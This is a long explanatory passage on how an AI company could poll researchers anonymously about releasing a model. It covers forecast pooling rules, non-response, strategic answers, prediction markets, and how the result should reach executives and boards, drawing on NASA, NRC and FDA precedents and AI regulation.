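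Sharing reasons seems safer than sharing numbers alone. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who received others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only the group's median, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. On Friday the organiser should therefore show the arguments for the highest and lowest estimates before showing what most people estimated. Monday's form should ask anyone who has changed their estimate what persuaded them. If the median risk falls from 1% to 0.2% and hardly anyone can name a new fact or argument, executives should suspect conformity.

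It also helps a worried researcher to see that someone else is worried. In another version of Asch's experiment, one of the actors gave the right answer, and the student then went along with the majority's mistake only a quarter as often.

### Discussing the estimates without revealing who gave them

Friday's discussion puts anonymity at risk, because colleagues will probably assume that anyone who argues for 3% wrote it. The facilitator can limit this by reading out each argument from the forms and asking everyone what evidence there is for or against it. People can then test an argument without saying whether they agree. Executives and the launch team's managers should stay away. If staff still seem nervous, the company could hold the discussion in writing through the outside host, as in the Delphi method, though this would be slower.

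A second round also complicates the voting tokens. If each person gets two unconnected tokens, nobody can link a person's Thursday answer to their Monday one. The company would then see the group's estimates change but not which individuals had changed their minds. It could also mistake a change in who answered for a change of opinion. Suppose 45 people answer on Thursday and nine of them want a delay. If four of those nine don't reply on Monday and everyone else gives the same answer as before, support for a delay would fall from 20% to 12%.

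Using one temporary code for both answers solves this problem, provided the host deletes the code when the poll closes. This weakens anonymity slightly, since two linked answers reveal more about a person than one. That is probably worth it for a group of 60, but it may not be for six hacking testers. In either case, the company should keep the first estimates and report them beside the second ones.

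### Using these methods to estimate AI risk

Researchers have begun to use structured rounds for AI risks, though mostly with outside experts. In December 2025 a team led by SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It set out nine models of how criminals might use AI in cyberattacks. Each broke the risk into factors, such as the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause. In a Delphi study, human experts estimated how AI would change these factors, based on an AI model's scores on hacking benchmarks. The team also used AI models to simulate experts.

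H's respondents could borrow the idea of breaking a risk into parts. A researcher may not know whether to put the chance of a billion-dollar attack at 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200, but may know a good deal about whether H can complete each stage of such an attack. The overall figure would still depend on guesses about criminals, and no one has yet been able to compare SaferAI's estimates with what happened.

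In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published a survey on biological risks of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The typical expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted certain safeguards.

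Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but tests in the spring of 2025 suggested that OpenAI's o3 model already had. Their 0.3% estimate was therefore out of date almost at once, although the 1.5% estimate was still usable because the question had stated its assumption. A release poll can also use stated assumptions when a test is unfinished. For example, staff could estimate the risk from H twice, once assuming it passes the remaining hacking test and once assuming it fails.

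### When only one day is available

If a company has only one day, for instance because a competitor's launch has brought its own forward, it should drop the live discussion before any other step. A meeting is the hardest part to schedule, the riskiest for anonymity and the easiest for senior people to dominate. Respondents could read a short summary of the evidence from 9:00 to 10:30, then spend an hour on a form with one pre-mortem question and the private estimates. The editor would have until 2:30 to prepare the anonymous spread and reasons, and final estimates would be due by 5:00.

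If that is still too much, the company should drop the second estimates and keep the first ones, with a box for reasons. It should not save time by cutting the reading, because 60 people who haven't seen the test results can't tell executives much about H. It also shouldn't replace the form with a show of hands on a video call.

Staff can write the pre-mortem before the final days, since they can imagine how a model might fail before they have its test results. If H's researchers had written theirs in January, someone could have tested the model in Portuguese before the evidence went out on February 16.

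## Combining the answers without hiding the minority

Suppose that by Monday evening 40 of the 60 researchers have given a final estimate of the chance that attackers will use model H to cause more than $1 billion in damage. Thirty of them say 1%, eight say 10% and two say 50%. Executives will probably ask for a single number, which could be 1%, 2% or more than 5% depending on the pooling rule, the formula that combines everyone's probabilities into one.

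### Three results from the same 40 forms

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. With 40 answers, it is halfway between the 20th and the 21st. Both are 1%, so the median is 1%.

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average:

(30 × 1% + 8 × 10% + 2 × 50%) / 40 = 210% / 40 = 5.25%

The third rule uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 1% is odds of 1/99, 10% is 1/9, and 50% is 1. The geometric mean of the odds is the 40th root of all 40 odds multiplied together:

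((1/99)³⁰ × (1/9)⁸ × 1²)^(1/40) ≈ 1/48.7

Odds of 1 to 48.7 are a probability of 1/49.7, or 2.0%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result, so *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) calls this rule the log-odds mean.

The choice of rule could decide whether the model is released. If a delay would cost $30 million and would certainly prevent a $1 billion loss, then, counting only money, it is worthwhile when the chance of the loss is above 3%. At that cut-off, the arithmetic mean favours delay and the other two rules favour release. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) proved in *Every pooling rule has its world* that for any two forecasts, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of the odds fall on the same side of 50%. The two means can fall on opposite sides of lower cut-offs, which are the ones that matter for disasters.

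Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap. When the company asked staff how much Claude Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity, the answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%.

### When each rule makes sense

According to Tammet and colleagues, averaging probabilities is correct when the answers describe alternative cases, only one of which is real. Perhaps the two researchers at 50% assume that attackers can escape detection by splitting a job across many accounts, and everyone else assumes that they can't. If each of the 40 people is equally likely to have made the right assumptions, the correct probability is the average, 5.25%, and the two researchers at 50% contribute 2.5 percentage points of it.

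The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense when everyone has considered the whole question and a very small answer reflects real knowledge. Suppose an outsider says 10% and an insider says 1 in 1,000. If the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, but the geometric mean falls from 1.0% to 0.3%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this kind of pooling as averaging the experts' evidence. A single answer of 0% makes the result zero whatever the other 39 people say, so the form should reject 0%.

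A median is useful when some answers may be typing errors or misreadings. But H's median would still be 1% if all ten of the more worried researchers changed their answers to 99%.

None of these rules works well when people hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 1%, and two testers independently find different problems, each of which would justify raising the estimate to 10%. Each problem multiplies the odds by 11, so together they raise the odds from 1/99 to 121/99, a probability of 55%. But both testers wrote 10%, so any average of their answers is 10%. If the eight researchers at 10% all saw the same failed test, the company should count that evidence once. If they saw eight unrelated problems, the risk from H could be far higher than any of the three pooled numbers.

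### Which rule forecasts better

Ville Satopää and five colleagues compared pooling rules in 2014, using forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of the odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. It was also narrowly the most accurate on about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, with a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better.

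The rule for combining forecasts hardly matters when forecasters mostly agree. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) pooled ten forecasts per question from an AI system and got Brier scores of 0.1140 with the mean and 0.1138 with the median.

These comparisons provide little evidence about rare disasters. If the disaster doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% has a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% has a score of 0.000001. The difference would be negligible in an average over hundreds of questions, even though one forecast is ten times the other.

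Satopää and his colleagues got even better results by "extremizing", which means pushing the pooled forecast further from 50% to correct for individual caution. This would be reckless for H, because multiplying the average log-odds by 2.5, a factor that forecasters have tried on Metaculus, would turn 2.0% into about 1 in 16,600. That factor also made the Metaculus forecasts worse by one common measure.

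A company should choose its main rule for combining the answers before the poll opens, so that nobody can pick the most convenient result afterwards. However, it should not rely on any single rule.

### What the executives should receive

The safest report shows all three results above the full distribution, in which 30 people answered 1%, eight answered 10%, two answered 50% and 20 didn't answer. Weights from seed questions could change the pooled numbers, but readers would still need to see the spread.

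The two researchers who answered 50% may have misread the question, or they may be the only people who ran a particular test. An executive can't tell which from the number alone. If one of them writes that the monitoring system missed 14 of 20 practice attacks, someone can check the log that evening. But if the other writes only that AI is moving too fast, the executives learn about a general worry but nothing about H.

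Passing on these reasons conflicts with the advice to keep comments separate from estimates. One solution is an optional comment box for anyone who answers 10% or more, with a warning that executives will know the comment supports a high estimate. The outside editor can remove personal details before passing the comment on.

### Forty people who make the same mistakes

If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of r, n answers carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

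n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 40 answers and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent answers is 40 / 12.7, or about three, which is roughly what all 60 researchers would give. Polling more employees whose answers are equally correlated barely helps, because this number can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here, even with 4,000 of them.

Asking people from different groups helps more. If answers from 20 staff and 20 outsiders had a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between the groups, their combined average would be worth about six independent answers. The formula also assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. If everyone underestimates the risk because of a faulty test, averaging their answers will not reveal the mistake.

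Colleagues' judgements can move together. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) studied an internal market where Google staff bet on company goals, and found strong correlations in trading among people who sat within a few feet of each other. These neighbours may have been sharing good information as well as mistakes. Google's share price also affected bets, which is harder to defend. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) found that when the shares rose 2%, bets on good news for the company were priced 3 to 4 percentage points higher than on an average day, and that the effect soon faded. A company whose staff own a lot of its stock should avoid comparing a poll taken after a rally with one taken after a crash.

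### The 20 people who didn't answer

Suppose 12 of the 40 respondents want to delay H. That is 30% of those who answered. Among all 60 researchers, the share could be as low as 20% if none of the 20 who didn't answer wants a delay (12/60), or as high as 53% if all of them do (32/60). The company therefore can't rule out a majority for delay. Any noise added for privacy widens the range of possible shares further.

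Researchers who don't respond might be busy and unworried, but they might also be afraid of being identified or convinced that executives will ignore the result. Assuming they would have answered like those who did hides the problem the poll is meant to find.

Only more answers can reduce this uncertainty. If 50 people respond and 15 want a delay, the share is still 30%, but the possible range among all 60 narrows to 25–42%. A researcher with no time for the full form should be able to submit just the vote. The company should also report response rates separately for testers and other staff, because two missing answers from those who ran the hacking tests may matter more than 18 from other staff.

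### People who answer to change the result

A respondent who wants a particular decision may give a dishonest number. How well this works depends on the pooling rule:

| Pooling rule | Original result | One person changes 10% to 90% | One person changes 1% to 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.25% | 7.25% | 5.2% |

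Someone who wants a delay can therefore distort the arithmetic mean most, while someone who wants a launch can distort the geometric mean most. The median resists both, but a coordinated group can still move it. If ten of the 30 people at 1% agreed to answer 10%, the median would rise to 5.5%, and if an eleventh joined them, it would rise to 10%.

Coordinated answers are hard to detect because honest agreement looks the same. Eleven testers who watched the same safeguard fail might all write 10% without having discussed it. Discarding similar answers would silence those testers, so the company should look for the evidence behind the answers instead.

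Other respondents may use the poll to complain about something else, such as a military contract or a cancelled project. A separate question about objections unrelated to H's risks gives them a place for these complaints. But some objections concern both company politics and H's risks, such as a researcher's doubt that executives would withdraw H after an incident.

Requiring a written reason for every estimate makes exaggeration take more effort and gives others a claim to check, but the reasons are a poor basis for grading the estimates. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had an AI model score the reasoning behind more than 55,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. The scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, and were more useful for identifying weak forecasters than the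 best ones. In a subsample that people also rated, their ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the AI scores. The human raters strongly favoured long explanations, although length had almost no relationship with accuracy. Executives could easily make the same mistake by giving a three-page warning more weight than a two-line one.

Scoring answers that the company can later check protects better against false alarms than against false reassurance. On the question of whether someone will get past H's safeguards by March 31, a researcher who believes the chance is 15% expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of about 0.13 for saying so and 0.33 for claiming 60%. On the question about the billion-dollar attack, someone who believes the chance is 1% adds 0.24 to their expected score by writing 50%, but only 0.0001 by writing 0.01%. A logarithmic score penalises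 errors near zero more heavily, as Tammet and colleagues explain, but only an attack would expose the person who wrote 0.01%.

Anonymous respondents also have no personal reputation to protect. The host can work around this by reporting scores for groups of respondents. If the ten people who gave H a risk of 10% or more forecast the safeguard failures better than the other 30, executives should take their next warning more seriously.

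### Betting instead of polling

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 20 cents suggests a probability of about 20%. Traders who know more can bet more, and anyone who exaggerates stands to lose money or prizes, so a market seems to solve several of a poll's problems.

The best evidence on company markets is the published version of *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), which studied Google, Ford and an unnamed basic materials company. The markets beat expert forecasts at all three, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25%. At Ford, staff predicted weekly car sales more accurately than the company's professional forecaster, but according to the 2013 version, this comparison covered only six models over 13 weeks, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance even by a lenient test. At the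 other two companies, the "experts" were mostly people who had helped set the ranges for the bets, and they may not have tried as hard.

Prices in Google's market were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. People working on a project, and their friends, were more likely to bet on its success. Other experienced employees bet against them, and the bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period. This correction might not work as well in H's market, because few people outside the testing team would know enough to bet against the testers.

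Rare disasters are much harder for a market to forecast than car sales. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the billion-dollar attack happens within a year, and it trades at 3 cents. A researcher who thinks the true chance is 1% must risk 97 cents to win 3. The expected profit is 2 cents after a year's wait, so few people will bother to correct the price. If the contract trades at 1 cent and a worried researcher thinks the chance is 3%, buying it is profitable on average. But by the researcher's own estimate, the bet will lose 97 times in 100, and the other three times it will win a small prize from a company that may be facing ruin.

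A market about whether to release H may also fail to reward a tester for a correct warning. Such markets usually cancel all bets if the company decides against the action, since nobody can then learn what would have happened. A tester who found a fatal flaw and bet heavily on disaster might persuade executives to hold H back, and would then get back only the original stake.

Past accuracy is also weak evidence that a market can estimate very small probabilities. Cowgill and Zitzewitz sorted trades into bands of five percentage points when they checked whether prices matched outcomes. A market could look accurate in the lowest band, from 0% to 5%, without distinguishing a 1-in-2,000 risk from a 1-in-50 one.

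Confidentiality is another obstacle. A live price for H's safety would be valuable to anyone trading the company's shares, and Google avoided markets on the goals most relevant to its share price. Staff might also use what they know on public betting sites such as Polymarket. The Information reported that four Polymarket accounts together made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by December 13, 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, US authorities charged a Google engineer with fraud in May 2026 over bets that allegedly relied on confidential company data.

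Managers have their own reasons to dislike markets. Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior management closed or restricted a market after it had forecast trouble with a project. Schwarz, who built Google's second internal market, describes a different failure in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024). About 15,000 employees had bet on that market by late 2022. That year it ran a contest about language models, but most of the questions were about Google's own plans. When OpenAI released ChatGPT six months into the contest, executives wanted forecasts of competitors' progress that the market didn't have.

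Anthropic announced its own internal market in 2024, with a "focus on decision-makers". For H, traders could bet on whether outside testers will defeat the safeguards by March 31. Those bets would pay out within weeks, so traders could learn from their mistakes. The poll would still need a question about the billion-dollar attack.

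## Deciding who sees the result and what it changes

On the evening of Monday, February 22, the outside host has 40 final answers about model H, and 12 of those researchers want to delay the release, which is due a week later. If nobody has decided beforehand who sees this result and what it must change, the executives who want to launch can decide both that night.

The company could treat the result purely as advice. It could also send the board a copy or require executives to respond to it in writing. A bad enough result could automatically trigger an outside review, a delay or a veto.

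### Advice, a copy to the board and a written answer

If the result is only advice, the chief executive weighs it against everything else and remains clearly responsible for the launch. Because the result triggers nothing automatically, executives have less reason to choose soft questions, and researchers have less reason to exaggerate. But executives can easily ignore advice, as BP's did before the explosion at Texas City.

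Sending the board a copy makes it harder for executives to hide the result. On the night before the Challenger launch, a NASA manager chose not to tell the shuttle programme's leaders about the engineers' objections. A rule that everyone receives the result at the same time would have removed that choice. Anthropic's board already gets internal feedback on Risk Reports, but normally after executives have approved them. A director who learns on March 2 that 30% of respondents wanted to delay H can only ask executives to withdraw it.

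Directors may also misread the figure, since most are not AI researchers and 30% might be normal for that staff. They would have more reason to study it if the launch needed their approval. Williams and Freund suggest in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

Answering in writing takes a few hours and makes executives address the reasons behind the votes. One respondent had written that H's monitoring system missed 14 of 20 practice attacks. A useful answer would be, "We changed the filter and repeated the attacks on February 24. It missed three. Until it misses none, we will release H only to vetted security firms." To discourage useless answers such as "We considered all views carefully," a director could check that each specific objection has received a specific reply. Executives can still launch a dangerous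 model after writing a thoughtful answer.

### A shuttle launch over two "no-go" votes

In June 2006 NASA had to decide whether to launch the space shuttle Discovery on July 1. Foam from a fuel tank had fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and Discovery's tank had shed a large piece in 2005. Engineers were now worried about the ice-frost ramps, pieces of foam that keep ice off brackets on the tank. NASA officially rated foam from the ramps as likely to cause catastrophic damage at some point in the shuttle programme without a redesign.

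Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, both voted "no-go". NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch anyway. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reports that Griffin thought the official risk rating was too pessimistic and that the foam did not directly threaten the crew, who could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue flight. NASA also needed to finish the station before the shuttles retired in 2010. No better ramp was ready, since the proposed replacement had done worse than the old design in wind-tunnel tests.

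O'Connor and Scolese crossed out the launch certificate's statement of agreement and wrote their own positions by hand. Both were still "no-go" because NASA might lose the vehicle. Neither would appeal, because the crew had a refuge. NASA put the certificate on its website. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reports that O'Connor said one reason for the vote was to make sure the decision went up to Griffin. The article calls a launch over such objections unprecedented.

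Discovery flew on July 4 and returned safely. That doesn't show that Griffin was right, because even a serious risk usually causes no accident on a single flight. But the two officials changed who made the decision, and Griffin had to defend it in public. He would have learned much less from an anonymous poll. He would have seen two votes for "delay" without knowing that they came from the heads of safety and engineering, or that both accepted the risk to the crew.

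An AI company could copy the part of this that doesn't depend on names. For example, if a quarter of H's testers wanted a delay, the chief executive could lose the right to delegate the decision and the board would have to meet before the launch, so that nobody below the board could quietly accept the risk.

NASA also has a procedure for staff with much less standing than O'Connor and Scolese. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains that anyone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can take the matter to a "technical authority", a chain of engineering, safety and medical officials that is independent of the project's managers. The two sides first agree on what they disagree about, then each describes the risks, and an official decides. The dissenter can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the administrator, and NASA forbids retribution.

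The dissenter has to bring a well-supported argument, which would have been difficult for Roger Boisjoly in 1986, who had no data for such a cold launch. Filing a dissent also takes nerve. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* warned staff that one is "a big deal". Hyde and colleagues describe a common problem they call "churn", in which people keep disputing a decision but nobody files a dissent that would force managers to resolve it. Answering a poll is much easier, so a poll could show managers how many people share an objection that nobody has formally made, though somebody would still have to argue the case.

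### The nuclear regulator's written decisions

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already taken, and can use a separate process to object to a draft. Under an NRC directive (2023), a panel, normally of three people, reviews the opinion. One member should come from a list that the dissenter may supply, and the dissenter's immediate boss can't chair the panel. The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the dissenter to agree to it, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a weaker complaint than the real one. The panel isn't allowed to consider the dissenter's qualifications or motives. A senior official then decides and gives written reasons, and the dissenter can appeal.

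The NRC does not accept anonymous submissions under this procedure, although it may pass them to investigators. Someone who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file the opinion and relay messages. The agency warns that this may not protect the person's identity and that members of the public can request its records. The panel needs to be able to question the dissenter. For H, the outside editor could relay messages as the manager does, by posting executives' follow-up questions where a respondent can use a random password to answer.

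The procedure used to be far too slow for a model launch. The 2023 targets were 135 working days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, or about ten months together. In March, Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported new targets of 11 to 15 working days for objections to drafts and 11 to 21 for differing professional opinions. The NRC now ranks each case by its importance to safety and lets the staff assigned to a case work on it full time. Mike King, who runs the agency's operations, said that staff use the two processes about ten times a year or less and that many of the issues matter little for safety.

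Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 working days, but they can't show that the NRC will judge a difficult case well in three weeks. Even 7.5 days is longer than the four full working days between H's poll and its launch. A company that wants to review serious objections properly has to leave time in the schedule or accept a later launch.

### An outside review, a delay or a veto

Outside reviewers are most useful when staff disagree about something that can be checked, such as whether H's monitoring works. These reviewers own no shares in the company and didn't design the test. Williams and Freund complain that independent review of Anthropic's Risk Reports is mandatory only under narrow conditions. Anthropic must also commission a review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A bad poll result could also trigger a review.

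Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment within 30 days. If a company starts looking for reviewers only after a bad result, the review delays the release by a month or more. For H, the company could contract two security researchers in January and give them a week with the model. The researchers could test the claim about the 14 missed attacks but could do little with a general feeling that H is unsafe.

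An automatic delay gives staff time to run the test that respondents said would change their minds. If the test goes well, executives can still launch H in April, whereas they couldn't undo an attack that happened in March. But a delay costs money, may hand customers to a less careful competitor and keeps H from people who would use it to repair software. It also gives respondents a reason to vote tactically, because each vote may stop a launch. A delay would do the least damage if it lasted two weeks, was used to run one named test and then ended automatically.

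A veto helps when executives have heard and understood a concern but decided to go ahead anyway, because more information wouldn't change their decision. But it would let people who barely know H overrule those who tested it. It's also doubtful that researchers with millions of dollars in shares would protect the public. And under the law of Delaware, where many American companies are registered, the board is responsible for managing the company and can't easily hand a decision like this to an anonymous ballot.

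Anonymous voters also bear no responsibility for the outcome. A chief executive who releases a dangerous model may lose their job and be sued, but a researcher who casts a careless vote never has to explain it. Supporters of polling can reply that executives still decide, so the votes are only evidence. That reply is good if the result is advisory or requires only a written answer or an outside review. It is weaker if the result automatically delays the release, and it fails if the result can veto the release, because then the anonymous voters decide.

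The written decision should name the executive who made it and give reasons other than the vote, so that nobody can use a favourable poll to avoid blame after an accident.

### How many objections should trigger a response

Suppose 60 researchers vote on every release. If a model is safe, each has a 5% chance of wanting a delay anyway, out of caution or because of a misreading. If it is dangerous, the chance is 20%. Five releases in every 100 are dangerous, and everyone judges independently. The chance of at least k objections is

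1 − Σ C(60, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁶⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1,

where p is 0.05 or 0.2 and C(60, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from 60.

| Objections that trigger an alarm | Chance of an alarm for a safe model | False alarms per 100 releases | Dangerous models caught, out of 5 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 55 | 5.0 | 8% |
| 6 | 8% | 7.5 | 4.9 | 40% |
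| 9 | 0.3% | 0.3 | 4.4 | 94% |

With a trigger of three, more than half of safe releases would set off an alarm. Executives would soon learn to dismiss alarms, including the correct ones.

Nine objections looks like an excellent trigger here mainly because the example assumes that staff object independently. Real colleagues share rumours, so one frightening message could produce nine objections to a safe model. They also divide up the work, so objections to a fatal flaw that only two testers have seen might never reach nine. A specific, checkable claim should get an answer even if only one person makes it.

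The best trigger depends on what the company must do after an alarm. If 100 releases produced 55 unnecessary alarms, answering each one in writing would take up some of the executives' time, but delaying the release each time, at $30 million per delay, would cost $1.65 billion. A trigger of six would reduce the cost of unnecessary delays to about $225 million. The company could therefore require a written answer after three objections but a delay only after nine.

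### How often drug regulators overrule their advisers

Advisers can have influence without a veto. The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' recommendations, although they aren't binding. Joseph Daval and colleagues found that its decisions on drugs matched 262 of 298 committee votes (88%) between 2010 and 2021, according to Craven (2023), in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*. When committees voted for a drug's first approval, the FDA approved it 97% of the time. When they voted against, the FDA withheld approval 67% of the time. Many of the approvals in the other 33% came years after the vote, so the FDA overruled its advisers outright less often than that figure suggests.

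The FDA can also be more cautious than its advisory committees. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* covered 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, on a wider range of products and decisions. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter.

In 2025 the FDA went against three of seven advisory committee votes (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes is a small sample, and if the true rate were still 16%, three or more disagreements would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

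High agreement doesn't prove that the votes changed anything, because officials and advisers read the same data and may have reached the same conclusion separately. The figures are still useful because anyone can see when the FDA goes against its advisers and ask why. An AI company could similarly tell its board how often it released a model on schedule after, say, a quarter of respondents had asked for a delay. If it did so every time, staff could reasonably question whether the polls served any purpose.

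### What the EU code and SB 53 require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, mentions anonymous staff surveys. In Measure 8.3 of the safety chapter, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". One of the seven example indicators of such a culture is that anonymous surveys show staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and are familiar with the company's safety framework.

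The code gives this survey only as an example, so a company can sign the code and never run one. The survey is also about whether people feel able to speak, so a company could run it every January without asking anyone about H. If a company did run a release poll, the code's record-keeping rules would probably apply, because signatories must track the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the EU's AI Office on request.

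*California SB 53* (2025) is stricter about reporting channels, but it doesn't require a poll either. A developer of the largest models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must let certain employees anonymously report serious dangers or breaches of the law. The developer must update the employee every month, and every quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing.

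LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* praises the reports to the board but points out large gaps. The channel is for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear which employees qualify. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight. The main worry about H is that criminals will direct it to attack computers. SB 53's definition could exclude that risk however large the damage, but a poll can still cover it.

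SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they carry out under their safety frameworks, and it lets California fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own framework. A company that wrote a staff poll into its framework might have to summarise every result and could be fined for skipping a poll. That would make its promise to run the poll more credible, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave the poll out of the framework.

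The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company announced that its experts saw almost no danger after ten of 40 had put the risk at 10% or more, the poll would be strong evidence against the company.

### Leaks, lawsuits and investors

A poll result is easy to leak because it can be reduced to a single percentage. By November 2026, more than two dozen people had already talked to Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, and "30% of researchers wanted to stop the launch" would have been simpler to report than their accounts. A leak could also make respondents feel exposed, even if nobody can link them to their answers. The company can reduce the damage by announcing in advance that it will publish a summary a month after the release.

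Courts can force a company to hand over much more than a poll's headline result. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the company's independent directors a memo criticising Sam Altman. He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Two years later he had to answer questions about the memo under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the transcript became public.

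Copying a lawyer on the result would probably not keep it out of court. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected employees' answers to a questionnaire, but the company's lawyers had prepared it and its top lawyer needed the answers to give legal advice, whereas a release poll serves a business decision. Even when attorney-client privilege applies, it covers what people told the lawyer, not the underlying facts, such as the 14 missed attacks.

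Some companies have asked judges to recognise a separate privilege for frank self-criticism, with little success. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states refused to apply such a privilege to routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. The judges thought companies had enough reason to do these reviews anyway, because avoiding accidents also avoids lawsuits.

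A company can legitimately delete the answers on a normal schedule if it has no reason to expect a lawsuit. Once it does expect one, it must preserve relevant records, and a judge can punish it for destroying them on purpose. A court can also override a promise to delete. In 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have erased. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. Anonymity may therefore make it easier for a court to demand poll answers, since disclosing them harms nobody's privacy. The host should never collect information that identifies respondents, because it may not be allowed to delete it later.

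When the Federal Trade Commission suspects unfair or deceptive practices, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers or testimony without suing first. The company is at risk if it tells customers that H is safe while holding a poll result that suggests otherwise, though a poll result showing that staff are worried isn't deceptive in itself.

The position is similar for investors. American law does not make a public company disclose every important fact immediately, and in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue over pure silence under the main anti-fraud rule, though they can sue over half-truths. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements in a share offering, the court said that a company may state that its conduct is legal without mentioning that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior ones. By the same logic, Anthropic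 could probably call a model's risks acceptable without reporting that two of 60 testers had objected. Leaving out the objections would be much harder to defend if half of the testers had objected.

The risk of insider trading is one more reason to limit early copies of the result to the directors and the executives who decide.

### Whether companies would stop asking

A company that never polls its staff has no bad result that could leak, and its lawyers may prefer that. The FDA's history shows how easily officials can avoid seeking advice. The share of newly approved drugs that first went to an advisory committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021 (Craven, 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*). BioSpace counted seven advisory committee meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024.

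Some of these decisions were plainly deliberate. In 2025 Nicole Verdun, then the FDA's head of cell and gene therapy, scheduled a meeting about a muscular dystrophy treatment from the company Capricor. Vinay Prasad, a more senior official, cancelled the meeting and later fired Verdun, and the FDA rejected the treatment in July, according to STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. A committee considered the treatment a year later and voted that Capricor had not proved its benefits (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). A vote in 2025 might also have supported the officials who avoided holding one.

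Leaders can avoid unwelcome advice by asking only safe questions, which is harder to spot than cancelling meetings. One FDA official, George Tidmarsh, wanted committees to discuss how to judge muscular dystrophy drugs in general instead of voting on a particular one, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. That is a sensible subject for experts, but their answer can't embarrass anyone who wants to approve or reject a particular drug. An AI company could similarly ask its staff every quarter whether its tests are improving and never ask whether to release H.

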